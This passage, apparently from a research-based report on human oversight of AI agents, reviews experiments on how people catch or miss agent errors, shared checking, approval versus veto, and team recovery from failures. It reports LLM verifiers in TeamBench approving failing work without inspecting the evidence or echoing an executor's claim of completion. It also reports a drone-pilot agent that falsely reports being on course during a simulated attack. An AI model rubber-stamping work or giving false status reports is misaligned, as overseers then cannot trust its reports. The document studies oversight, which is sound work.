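| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
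| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks. Participants often asked the agent to check its own code, which may just repeat the agent's original misunderstanding. They did much better when they tested a specific risk that came from the requirements, resolving 26 defects in the 40 tasks where they did this and two in the other 31 tasks. The people who tested specific risks may also have been better programmers, so telling everyone to do so might not help as much.

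Participants were mostly unaware that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had resolved the defect (4.30 and 4.12 in the first half of the experiment). This makes it less convincing to object that they were rationally choosing to check less. One participant did say that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if something important depended on the code. But a person who deliberately skips a check should be unsure about the result, and these participants seem to have thought they had checked enough.

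The automatic check probably made participants more confident than they should have been. Half of the code that passed at the first attempt had silent defects, though participants couldn't have known this at the start. At work, where most code that passes is correct, people might check it even less.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code and testing it again, so the difference does not mean that participants would have found the missed defects with five more minutes.

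People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was, as long as each rating was compared with that person's usual one. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. People use such scales too differently for a manager to compare employees, but asking someone whether they checked this piece of work more carefully than usual may be more informative than asking whether they think it is right.

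Sensors were less useful, as eye movements and heart data did not reliably distinguish the people who caught a defect. People spent less of their time typing when they caught a defect, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Software that rewards constant activity could therefore reward worse oversight.

### Knowing the work and knowing the agent

In the coding experiment, people who often delegated complex tasks to AI caught no more silent defects than people who rarely did (*p* > .48). Knowing Python helped more. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend was statistically significant (*p* = .041).

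This fits the earlier point that people don't find out they were wrong when they accept a silent defect. After a year of using a coding agent, they can be very confident but no better at knowing what to test.

The result is awkward for organizations that hope agents will let people do work they couldn't do themselves. A beginner with a coding agent can now produce a program that an experienced developer would have written, but still can't check it as well as that developer could. One participant in the experiment admitted accepting code without understanding all of it, though they understood the expected output. Less experienced people were not correspondingly less confident, so a manager can't rely on them to ask for help.

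### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

A visible mistake can make people careful again. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person said that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested how long this renewed care lasts.

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers had expected the visible failure to have its strongest effect on the very next task. Overall, it made almost no difference, as participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the experiment and 40% of those that came after it.

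The researchers call this result suggestive, and it rests on little data. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more catches would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. The difference is barely significant when the analysis treats each person as one case (*p* = .046). People also faced different programming tasks in different positions, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

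The low figure is also odd if the effect of a failure simply fades. If people became alert after a failure and then relaxed, their catch rate should have returned to roughly the 39% that others caught before any failure in that half, but it fell far below that. A correct answer soon after a failure may reassure people more than if nothing had gone wrong, but with six people, chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the overall rate implies 14 catches after a failure but the two groups add up to 13.

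### Approving each action or holding a veto

An organization can also change when a person gets to object. It can require the agent to wait for approval, or it can let the agent go ahead unless the person vetoes the action. The two can look almost the same when the person is paying attention, but under a veto, a distracted person lets everything through.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared them in an experiment where each participant supervised four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers on the ground, and someone had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of the mission, the participant chose a route for a convoy that had to avoid enemies. The analysis included 41 people, who each flew four five-minute missions with a different level of autonomy:

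- In the manual mission, the person chose every label.
- In the advice mission, the agent suggested a label, but the person still had to select it.
- In the consent mission, the agent selected the label, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- In the veto mission, the agent selected and confirmed the label, and the person could reopen it and change it.

The drones missed two targets in each mission. They also mislabeled two in every mission except the manual one, where they assigned no labels. The researchers had told participants that the drones were about 90% reliable. They report these averages, along with the number of people who chose a wrong route:

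| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload score | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Stress score | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Wrong routes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto both led to higher accuracy, lower workload and less stress than the other two arrangements, with no significant difference between them. The veto asks less of people, but participants using it left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found the smallest share of missed targets. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent works best because it saves effort while keeping the person involved in each decision.

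The scores also suggest that people weren't very good supervisors under either arrangement. If the percentages refer to all 26 targets in a mission, drones that nobody corrected would have got 22 right, or about 85%. The average under the veto was 23, so people corrected, on balance, about one of the drones' four mistakes. Under consent they corrected about 1.2. They had to click on every label to approve it, but evidently didn't always examine it first.

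The experiment provides little direct evidence about decisions. One person chose a wrong route under consent and two did under the veto, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were extreme. These may have included some of the people who relied on the drones most, so the experiment could understate the risks of a veto.

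Its veto was also mild, because a person could undo the agent's action at no cost. At work, it may be too late to undo a sent email or a completed payment. This is a reason to require approval where an action is expensive or impossible to reverse, since *C* is high there, and to use a veto for the rest. If an agent takes 100 actions a day and five are payments, an employee who takes a minute to approve each action spends 100 minutes. If they approve only the payments, they can spend four minutes on each and still save 80 minutes.

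Five-minute missions are too short to show whether people keep reading what they approve. The drones found 24 targets per mission, so a participant had to approve a prefilled label every 12 or 13 seconds. After a few weeks of this, approval could become a reflex. Records of how people approve agents' actions at work are better evidence of whether that happens.

### What the remedies cost

Some remedies interrupt people when they would otherwise accept the agent's work. A cognitive forcing function makes them think about the problem before or while they receive the AI's help. For example, before showing the "accept" button, a review page could ask the reviewer which requirement they tested. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such functions in an experiment with 199 people and found that the functions can reduce over-reliance on AI advice.

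*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this idea to code review and warns about its drawbacks. Forcing functions slow reviewers down and take mental effort. They may improve average results in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. If each interruption takes 30 seconds, someone who approves 200 actions a day would spend 100 minutes on interruptions. If the deadline stays the same, reviewers will probably make up the time by reading less. The book cites evidence that time pressure made people's automation errors more severe, although not more frequent.

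Training is another popular suggestion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends teaching people what errors to expect and how to notice when their attention is slipping, along with enforced breaks and task rotation. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Participants in both the flight simulator and the coding experiment had received clear warnings. General advice to be careful therefore seems a weak remedy, but teaching people how to test a particular kind of work might be more effective.

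In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults do a flight task by hand for ten minutes, hand it to a program for ten and then take it back. Participants performed no worse after taking it back, so these short rotations did not seem to harm their skills. But when asked afterwards what had gone wrong while the program was running, they reported only 25% to 50% of its deviations, depending on the task. The experiment had no group that supervised the program without rotation, so it doesn't show whether rotation made participants more watchful.

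Feedback looks more promising. Halfway through the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had really performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants became better at recognizing a defect, while the share of tasks with extra checks stayed at about 92%. One participant said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect "a trap" in the others.

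The improvement may also have come from practice, because every participant received the feedback. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to find out which programs were wrong before they can tell the person who accepted them. Confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed after the feedback, going from 4.17 to 4.09, so people may need regular feedback to learn how often they miss defects.

Seeded errors could supply that feedback. The organization plants known mistakes in the agent's work, checks whether the supervisor catches them, and removes any the supervisor missed before anyone uses the work. None of these experiments tested this remedy. The flight simulator result is loosely related, because people monitored the changeable program better than the steady one. Deliberately making a good agent less reliable would be a bad way to copy that result. If an agent is right 99% of the time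 and someone lowers this to 90%, a supervisor who catches 80% of the errors brings it back only to 98%.

Seeding also takes time. If a supervisor checks 400 pieces of work a month and the organization seeds one in 20, somebody has to invent 20 believable errors, and the supervisor spends time correcting work that was fine. In return, the organization learns how well the supervisor checks. If the supervisor catches 13 of the 20, the best estimate of *d* is 65%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The seeds have to resemble the agent's real errors, or the supervisor will learn to find the wrong kind of error. And if alertness really disappears after one correct piece of work, seeding one in 20 would do little to keep the supervisor alert.

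Under Lijo's model, the alternative is to make checks faster. If the average time to find an error falls from five minutes to two, the threshold in the example above drops from 0.85% to 0.34%, and a person who checks the ideal amount lets through fewer than half as many errors. An agent could help by linking each figure in a report to the line of the document it came from. None of these studies tested this prediction on people, and the circuit-board experiment is a reason for caution, because a person can follow every link and still not take in what it shows.

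## When several people share the checking

Many organizations assign an important check to two or more people, which is called human redundancy. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram, or two nurses calculate the same dose of a medicine. The people can check at the same time (parallel) or one after the other (sequential). Human redundancy is a natural remedy for over-reliance on an AI teammate, since a second person may notice what an inattentive first person missed.

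If each person catches a share *p* of the errors, and one person's misses have nothing to do with another's, then *n* people together catch

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds 70% of faulty components. Together, two such inspectors would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%.

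Each extra checker adds less than the one before, and a good first checker leaves few errors for anyone else to catch. In the furniture-shop example, one address in 100 was wrong, a clerk caught nine errors in ten, and a missed error wasted three hours. A second clerk would catch nine-tenths of the errors the first one missed, or 9% of all errors. This would save an average of 0.01 × 0.09 × 180, or about 0.16 minutes, per address, but each check would take a minute. A wrong address would have to waste more than 18 hours of work to justify the second check. Even in theory, a second checker makes sense mainly where errors do a lot of harm or the first checker misses many of them.

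A second checker may also catch no more errors than the first would with extra time. In Lijo's model of checking, two independent people who each look for *V* minutes both miss an error with probability *e*^(−2*V*/κ), the same as one person who looks for twice as long. Any further advantage has to come from the second person knowing something the first doesn't. In the charity-dinner example, the colleague who booked the hall is a better second reader than someone with the same knowledge as the chair.

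### Why colleagues are not independent

People's misses overlap even if nobody reduces their effort, because an error that is hard for one person tends to be hard for others. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant in twelve resolved the silent defect in the hardest task, and nine in twelve resolved the one in the refunds task. The average is 42%, so two people whose misses were independent would catch 66%. But if we calculate each defect separately, a second person would raise the catch rate less for the hard defect (from 8% to 16%) than for the easy one (from 75% to 94%), and the average for two people would be 55%.

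Knowing that a colleague shares a task can also lead to social loafing, which is a drop in individual effort. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others, and the same effect occurs when they watch for signals. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka cites an experiment in which people trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

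The psychologists Karau and Williams argue that people loaf when they expect their effort to achieve little. People who share a check have good reason to expect this, because one careful person can often do the whole job. According to Cymek's summary of the research, loafing is worse when nobody can tell who did what, when everyone contributes the same thing and when the colleague is good at the task. People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak colleague.

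A second checker still helps if both people loaf a little. Two people checking independently catch more errors than one person working alone as long as each catches more than 1 − √(1 − *p*) of them, where *p* is the share one person would catch alone. That threshold is 45% for people who would catch 70% alone and 68% for people who would catch 90%.

Larger groups are riskier. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe an argument by Sagan, who wrote about security forces at nuclear sites. If each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, a team of two or three does better than one person, but a larger team eventually does worse. The pattern appears, for example, if someone who catches 90% of errors alone loses 15 percentage points with every colleague who joins:

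| People checking | Each person catches | The team catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | 45% | 91% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |

The steady loss with each added reviewer is an assumption. The experiments on shared monitoring of automation used pairs, so they can't show whether a fourth or fifth reviewer does this much harm.

### Two people watching the same automation

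*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone in a simple flight simulator. The pilot kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. A computer aid announced these events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told everyone that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. In the crews, a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring while working through 75 multiplication problems.

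On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, two people checking independently should together miss only about 0.6. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could easily have missed one half that size. The events were not hard to see, since people without an aid in another experiment in Skitka's NASA report missed an average of only 0.18 out of six.

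Loafing may explain why the co-pilots didn't help, but the arithmetic also kept them busy. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to speak up in time. The researchers didn't measure how closely each person watched the gauges, so we can't tell whether the co-pilots failed to look or looked and kept quiet.

Teaching people about these particular errors and how to prevent them helped a little. Crews and individuals who received this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimistic conclusion about training. But the training did not reduce the number of missed events, and neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen had a significant effect.

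In their 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues recorded participants' checks directly. At the Technical University of Berlin, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant, which involved ordering supplies, exchanging coolant and monitoring an automated system. The system diagnosed one reaction chamber after another, for example as "temperature high". To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who sat behind a partition and monitored the same system. The researchers told these participants that only the pair's joint performance would count.

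The system made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes, all of them correct. The first three rows of this table show how many diagnoses participants fully checked, and the last two are calculations from the formula:

| | Diagnoses fully checked |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| A pair, counting each diagnosis that either partner checked | 125 |
| Two independent people, each as careful as someone alone | 137 |
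| Two independent people, each as careful as someone with a partner | 119 |

The drop from 112 to 85 is significant (*p* = .03). The 137 is the number of diagnoses that at least one partner would check if each independently checked 78%, the rate for a person working alone. Both would then skip about 5% (0.22²). Real pairs checked fewer than 137 but slightly more than the number in the last row. The shortfall therefore came from lower effort, not from partners happening to check the same diagnoses.

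Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because pairs checked 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than the 112 checked by one person (*p* = .18). That conclusion is too strong. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for people working alone, and the experiment was too small to distinguish this 40% reduction from chance. The published test also seems to count each pair twice, because its degrees of freedom imply 36 separate scores. The experiment does show that the second person added little coverage for the extra work, since the two partners together made 57 more full checks than one person did but covered only 13 more diagnoses.

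More worryingly, people with partners checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. The pairs had a clear lead for about the first eight minutes, then lost most of it. Colleagues who share a check for months could end up further from the theoretical 137 than these pairs did, although nobody has run the experiment long enough to find out.

### Telling people that their own work counts

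The partners in the 2016 experiment knew that nobody would evaluate them individually. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek tested whether expecting individual evaluation would help. As before, some participants worked alone and others had a partner. Some of those with partners expected only a team evaluation, while others expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

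People who expected only a team evaluation checked less and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Two of them together did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as those working alone, and pairs of them did better than one person.

Surprisingly, a 25% loss was enough to cancel the second person's contribution. If one person working alone catches a fraction *p* of the failures, two people who each catch 0.75*p* independently will together catch 1.5*p* − 0.5625*p*². This equals *p* only when *p* is about 89%. So either people working alone were already very good, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain.

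An earlier Berlin experiment supports the remedy but suggests a weaker effect. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) also found that people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Telling participants they would get individual feedback reduced the problem, but the paper doesn't report that it disappeared.

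In both experiments, the feedback came after the work ended, so the expectation alone changed people's behaviour. At work, employees would soon notice if the feedback never came. To provide it, an organization needs to know who checked what and whether they were right. A log of who opened each file is easy to keep, but the robot inspection study suggests that people can look at everything and still miss more defects. Seeded errors would be a better basis for feedback, as long as the organization records which reviewer caught each one and not just whether the team did.

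### Checking one after the other

Colleagues usually review documents and code in sequence, and the second reviewer can often see what the first one decided. This strongly affects how much effort reviewers put in.

Cymek describes two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second person couldn't see the first person's verdicts, neither person loafed. When the second person could see verdicts from a highly reliable partner, they checked much less, found fewer defects, and didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. The first person kept checking as before. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

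The first reviewer's actual performance seems to affect the second reviewer more than the first reviewer's reputation does. In an experiment by Conte and Jacobs that Cymek also describes, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In Bertović's study of ultrasonic inspection, some second inspectors heard that the first inspector was very experienced. The first inspector found only 66% of the flaws, and the second inspectors who had heard the praise did as well as those who hadn't.

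Cymek's own two experiments tested sequential checking without competing work. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which they had to distinguish from the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E. As in the robot inspection study, participants uncovered each image with the mouse, and a coloured frame showed when they were taking too long.

The experiment with hidden verdicts, which included 60 people, again showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found an average of 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people as good as those working alone should find about 64% between them. (Cymek gives 64.9%, but the published averages give 63.7%.) The pairs did better than that because each member found slightly more than people working alone did, a difference that could easily be chance. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of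 3 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In the other experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that their partner had supposedly made. In fact, the researchers had placed them. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, and then the supposed partner missed all nine targets in the last 80. Cymek reports these averages:

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
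|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Targets found in the last 80 images, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in all 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. The difference therefore came partly from first inspectors, who may have tried harder because they knew a colleague would see their marks. Second inspectors hardly ever raised a false alarm, and they seem to have become reluctant to add a mark that their reliable partner had not made. That habit is dangerous in a reviewer, although they still found about as many of the last nine targets as people working alone.

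The pairs in this experiment were partly artificial because the second inspectors never saw their partners' real marks. Each pair's score therefore combines the results of two people who had not worked in sequence. The second inspector might have behaved differently with a real partner, who would have found some of the last nine targets and missed others.

The most likely reason visible verdicts caused more loafing in 2022 is that participants had other things to do. Cymek suggests this explanation but notes that the experiments differed in several ways. If it is right, the 2022 experiments are a better guide to most offices than the letter search, because a colleague who reviews an agent's work usually has other work to do.

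It is also unclear how much of the gain in pairs came from having two people, because pairs spent about twice as long on each image as people working alone. Nobody tested one inspector who searched every image twice, but under Lijo's model such an inspector would have done just as well as a pair. A company could try that before it hires a second reviewer, although one person searching twice may repeat their mistakes.

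These results may apply even when only one person reviews an LLM agent. If the agent reports that it checked its own work and found no problems, the reviewer is in much the same position as a second inspector who sees a reliable partner's verdict. One precaution would be to hide the agent's report until the reviewer records their own opinion. The sequential experiments support this for human partners, at least when the reviewer is busy, but none used an AI as the first inspector.

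### Feeling responsible for an AI teammate's mistakes

People may loaf less beside an AI than beside a colleague if they feel they can't share responsibility with a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people feel this way. In four online experiments with about 300 to 600 people each, participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't say which member had caused it. Participants then divided responsibility between the members on a slider, where 100 meant the person was fully responsible and 0 meant the teammate was.

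In the first experiment, participants imagined being on the team. They gave themselves an average of 47.8 points when the teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague (*p* = .036). In later experiments, the difference was about 10 points when people judged themselves and between 9 and 14 when they judged another employee. Results were similar for serious and minor mistakes.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose its actions. In their analysis, ratings of the two members' autonomy accounted for about 44% of the effect. The researchers found no evidence that people took more responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth.

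This is encouraging, but people who say they are responsible do not necessarily check. The participants read about a mistake that had already come to light, and they had no work to inspect. In the Berlin experiment of 2016, people with partners fully checked a quarter fewer diagnoses than people working alone. A questionnaire about responsibility would have missed this loafing, because both groups reported about the same motivation and liability for the monitoring.

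Each story also involved only one person and one AI. If three colleagues supervise the same agent, each may agree that people are responsible for its mistakes but still assume one of the other two will find them.

### Reviewers who approved failing work

An organization might use another AI as the second reviewer, since a program doesn't get bored. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by dividing software and data tasks among three LLM agents. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote the code without seeing them, and a verifier compared the result with the requirements and approved or rejected it. The operating system enforced these roles, so no agent could do the whole job itself. An automatic grader then tested the finished work.

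When the verifiers gave a verdict on work that the grader failed, they approved it 49.4% of the time. This rate ranged from 36% to 77% across three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model rejected good work in under 19% of cases. The verifiers gave no verdict in 942 of 2,025 runs. If missing verdicts count as rejections, the approval rate for failing work falls to 22.3%.

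Some verifiers approved work without opening the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Repeating the claim resembles what people did when they could see a reliable partner's verdict, though the cause may be quite different. In a separate test with a Google model, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, because verifiers sometimes interfered with work that was nearly right. So a second reviewer who can change the work can make it worse.

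Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with 18 people. In some, one person did everything. In others, a person acted as verifier for an AI planner and an AI executor, or three people took one role each. The researchers later ran the automatic grader on the results:

| | One person alone | One person with two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median duration | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
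| Median number of recorded actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions in which the verifier approved the work | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Sessions that passed every automatic check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of automatic checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |

The people who worked with agents mostly approved the result within a few minutes. The three-person teams worked much longer, but their verifiers also approved everything. When Kim and colleagues asked team members what had most affected the outcome, 17 of 32 answers mentioned time pressure, 14 mentioned information that had not reached everyone, and only four mentioned missed verification. People rated the verifier's role as highly valuable, even though verifiers wrote the fewest messages.

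The evidence from these sessions is too weak to show that three people verify no better than one person working with two agents. Participants chose their own tasks, and most of the three-person teams' tasks were hard. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests when they graded the work afterwards, so some of the failures may not be real. Many people who worked with agents said they had sometimes overridden the grader, so they may have approved work they knew had failed. The researchers' rules exclude these people, and anyone who finished in under five minutes, from comparisons of results, which rules out at least nine of the 17 sessions with agents. The approval rates therefore don't measure how many errors people can find, though the speed of approval is still worth taking seriously.

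### Several people over one LLM agent

None of these experiments had several people check the same LLM agent's work and then counted the errors they missed. The Berlin pairs shared an automated system that gave short diagnoses, and the sequential pairs searched for defects without an AI. In *TeamBench*, people worked either with agents or with one another, but not both. The pairs in Johnson and colleagues' experiment shared an AI but had no errors to find.

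Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) came somewhat closer to testing shared checking in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*. They asked 239 people to make criminal justice decisions with advice from an AI. In some conditions, an external human approver had also validated the advice. Participants who saw only explanations were better at overriding wrong advice, and those who had first seen the AI make a series of correct decisions were worse. These results give no sign that another person's approval made participants more careful. But participants received the approval only as information and did not divide the checking with the approver.

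A direct test would give the same agent-written work, with planted defects, to people working alone and to pairs. In some pairs, partners would see each other's verdicts, and some pairs would expect individual feedback. The test would need to be large. Suppose one person catches 39% of silent defects, as in the coding experiment. Two people working independently would together catch 63%, but if each lost a quarter of their effectiveness, as in the 2018 experiment, they would catch 50%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 63% from 50%, researchers would need about 230 defects in each condition, or 115 pairs if each pair faced two defects.

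The same experiment could test whether colleagues do better with different checks than with identical ones. In the charity-dinner example, one person could compare every number with the old version while another checked the names and dates. Each would know that nobody else was checking their part, which should reduce loafing, since people loaf more when their contributions are interchangeable. But if the person checking the numbers missed the 80 seats, nobody else would have the job of finding them.

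## Recovering when the agent or its instruments fail

Finding an error helps only if the team can still correct it. In the charity-dinner example, anyone who spots the missing seating limit can type it back in. Correcting an AI teammate that is flying a drone is harder, because the drone keeps moving while people work out what is wrong, and they may have to make the correction through the agent that caused the problem.

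The Arizona State researchers studied this in a third drone experiment. They tested team situation awareness by deliberately making things fail.

### Ten missions with planned failures

Twenty-two pairs of people aged 18 to 36 served as navigators and photographers. The researchers told them the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was a trained experimenter in another room, who imitated the real program's limited language and its failure to anticipate what others needed. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions, four in one session and six in another a week or two later.

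Nothing failed in the first mission. Each of the other nine contained an equipment failure, which the researchers call an "automation failure", and an agent failure, which they call an "autonomy failure". The last mission also included a simulated cyber-attack. Teams had five to seven minutes to deal with each equipment or agent failure, and they overcame it if they took a good photograph of the affected target in that time. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, and Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, describe the failures and their solutions:

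| Type | What went wrong | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The photographer's screen stopped showing the waypoints, distance and remaining time | Get the information from a teammate |
| Equipment | The pilot's screen stopped showing altitude and airspeed and, in a worse version, distance and time as well | Send the pilot the readings from another screen |
| Agent | The pilot kept asking for information it had already received | Resend it until the pilot understood |
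| Agent | The pilot left for the next target before the photographer had taken the picture | Notice this and tell the pilot to go back |
| Agent | The pilot misunderstood a message and, for example, set the altitude for the wrong target | Notice the wrong setting and repeat the right one |
| Cyber-attack | The pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course | Notice the contradiction and alert "Intel", a contact outside the team |

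With practice, teams overcame more of the equipment failures but fewer of the agent failures, and they handled the cyber-attack poorly. Their mission scores and efficiency at targets rose over the same period, so they were evidently getting better at the job but not at correcting the agent.

The order of the failures may explain part of the decline. Grimm and Lematta give slightly different schedules, but in both, the hardest agent failure (a wrong setting after a misunderstanding) accounted for one of the four agent failures in missions 2 to 5 and at least two of the five after that. The last mission also had 20 targets, while the others had about 12. Teams may therefore have faced harder failures with less time to handle them, without getting worse at handling any given failure.

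### Why a faulty agent is harder to correct than a blank screen

A photographer whose screen goes blank can see immediately what is missing and ask for it, but an AI pilot that has misunderstood an altitude can't report the mistake because it hasn't detected it. A teammate has to infer the mistake from what the drone does, which requires a good idea of what the drone should be doing. Lematta argues that agent failures therefore call for an accurate mental model of how the pilot normally behaves. This was difficult because the pilot never confirmed that it had understood an instruction, so teammates couldn't tell from its silence whether it had.

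The other two teammates also had to work through the faulty agent to fix the problem. Only the agent, as pilot, could fly the drone, so they couldn't take the controls. They had to keep writing to it until it understood, though it had just failed to understand their messages.

In the cyber-attack, even that approach failed, because the pilot's messages were false. The navigator and photographer had to trust their own screens over the pilot's messages and then report the pilot to an outsider. By then they had spent nine missions learning to correct a confused pilot by resending the right information, which may have prepared them badly for a pilot that was working against them.

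Some agent failures were easy to notice, though, such as a pilot asking the same question for the fifth time. This kind of failure tests whether people persist, and a team could fail by giving up on the pilot too soon.

### The navigator who went quiet

The researchers describe two teams in the last mission to illustrate recovery. One team overcame every failure, including the cyber-attack, and all three members wrote more often during each one. In the other team, members wrote more during the equipment failure and overcame it. That team did not overcome the agent failure, when the navigator sent no messages, or the cyber-attack, when the photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or didn't realize anything was wrong.

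Two teams are weak evidence that silence caused the second team's failures, especially when researchers choose one because it did well and the other because it did badly. Silence could plausibly have hurt the team, because the navigator knew the route and the limits at each waypoint, and saying nothing left the photographer to correct the pilot alone. But if somebody goes quiet during a crisis in half of all teams, and this makes no difference to the result, then in one of every four such pairs only the losing team would have a silent member. The navigator may also have gone quiet because the team was already in trouble.

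Comparing the two teams doesn't show whether flexible teams recover better, either. The researchers describe the successful team's communication as more rigid, but its determinism, the measure of repetition used in the earlier experiments, was lower (48% versus 54%).

### What successful teams wrote during failures

A later analysis used the messages from all 22 teams. The researchers divided the teams into three groups according to their mission scores, their efficiency at targets and the number of failures they overcame. They then counted how often members pushed information (sent it unasked) and pulled it (asked for it). These are the average numbers of messages per minute:

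| | No failure | Equipment failure | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed, best teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Pushed, middle teams | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Pushed, weakest teams | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulled, best teams | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Pulled, middle teams | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Pulled, weakest teams | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

Every group communicated more when something failed. The best teams pushed 28% more information during agent failures than during equipment failures, while the weakest teams pushed nearly the same amount during both. The groups did not differ in their total number of messages (*p* = .80), so the best teams weren't simply more talkative.

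The researchers expected good teams to ask fewer questions under pressure, but the best teams asked more. The researchers concluded that requests are particularly important when an AI teammate fails. That conclusion is doubtful because the counts include the pilot's messages. In one of the agent failures, the pilot followed a script that required it to ask for the same thing repeatedly, so some of the extra requests came from the experimenter.

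The rates for pushing information are also hard to interpret, because the researchers divided the number of messages by the time a team spent on the failure. If a solution takes four messages, a team that finishes in two minutes sends two a minute, and a team that takes four minutes sends one. The faster team seems to communicate more, although both sent the same number. The researchers also identified the best teams partly by how many failures they overcame, so the table can't show that pushing more information would help a weak team recover.

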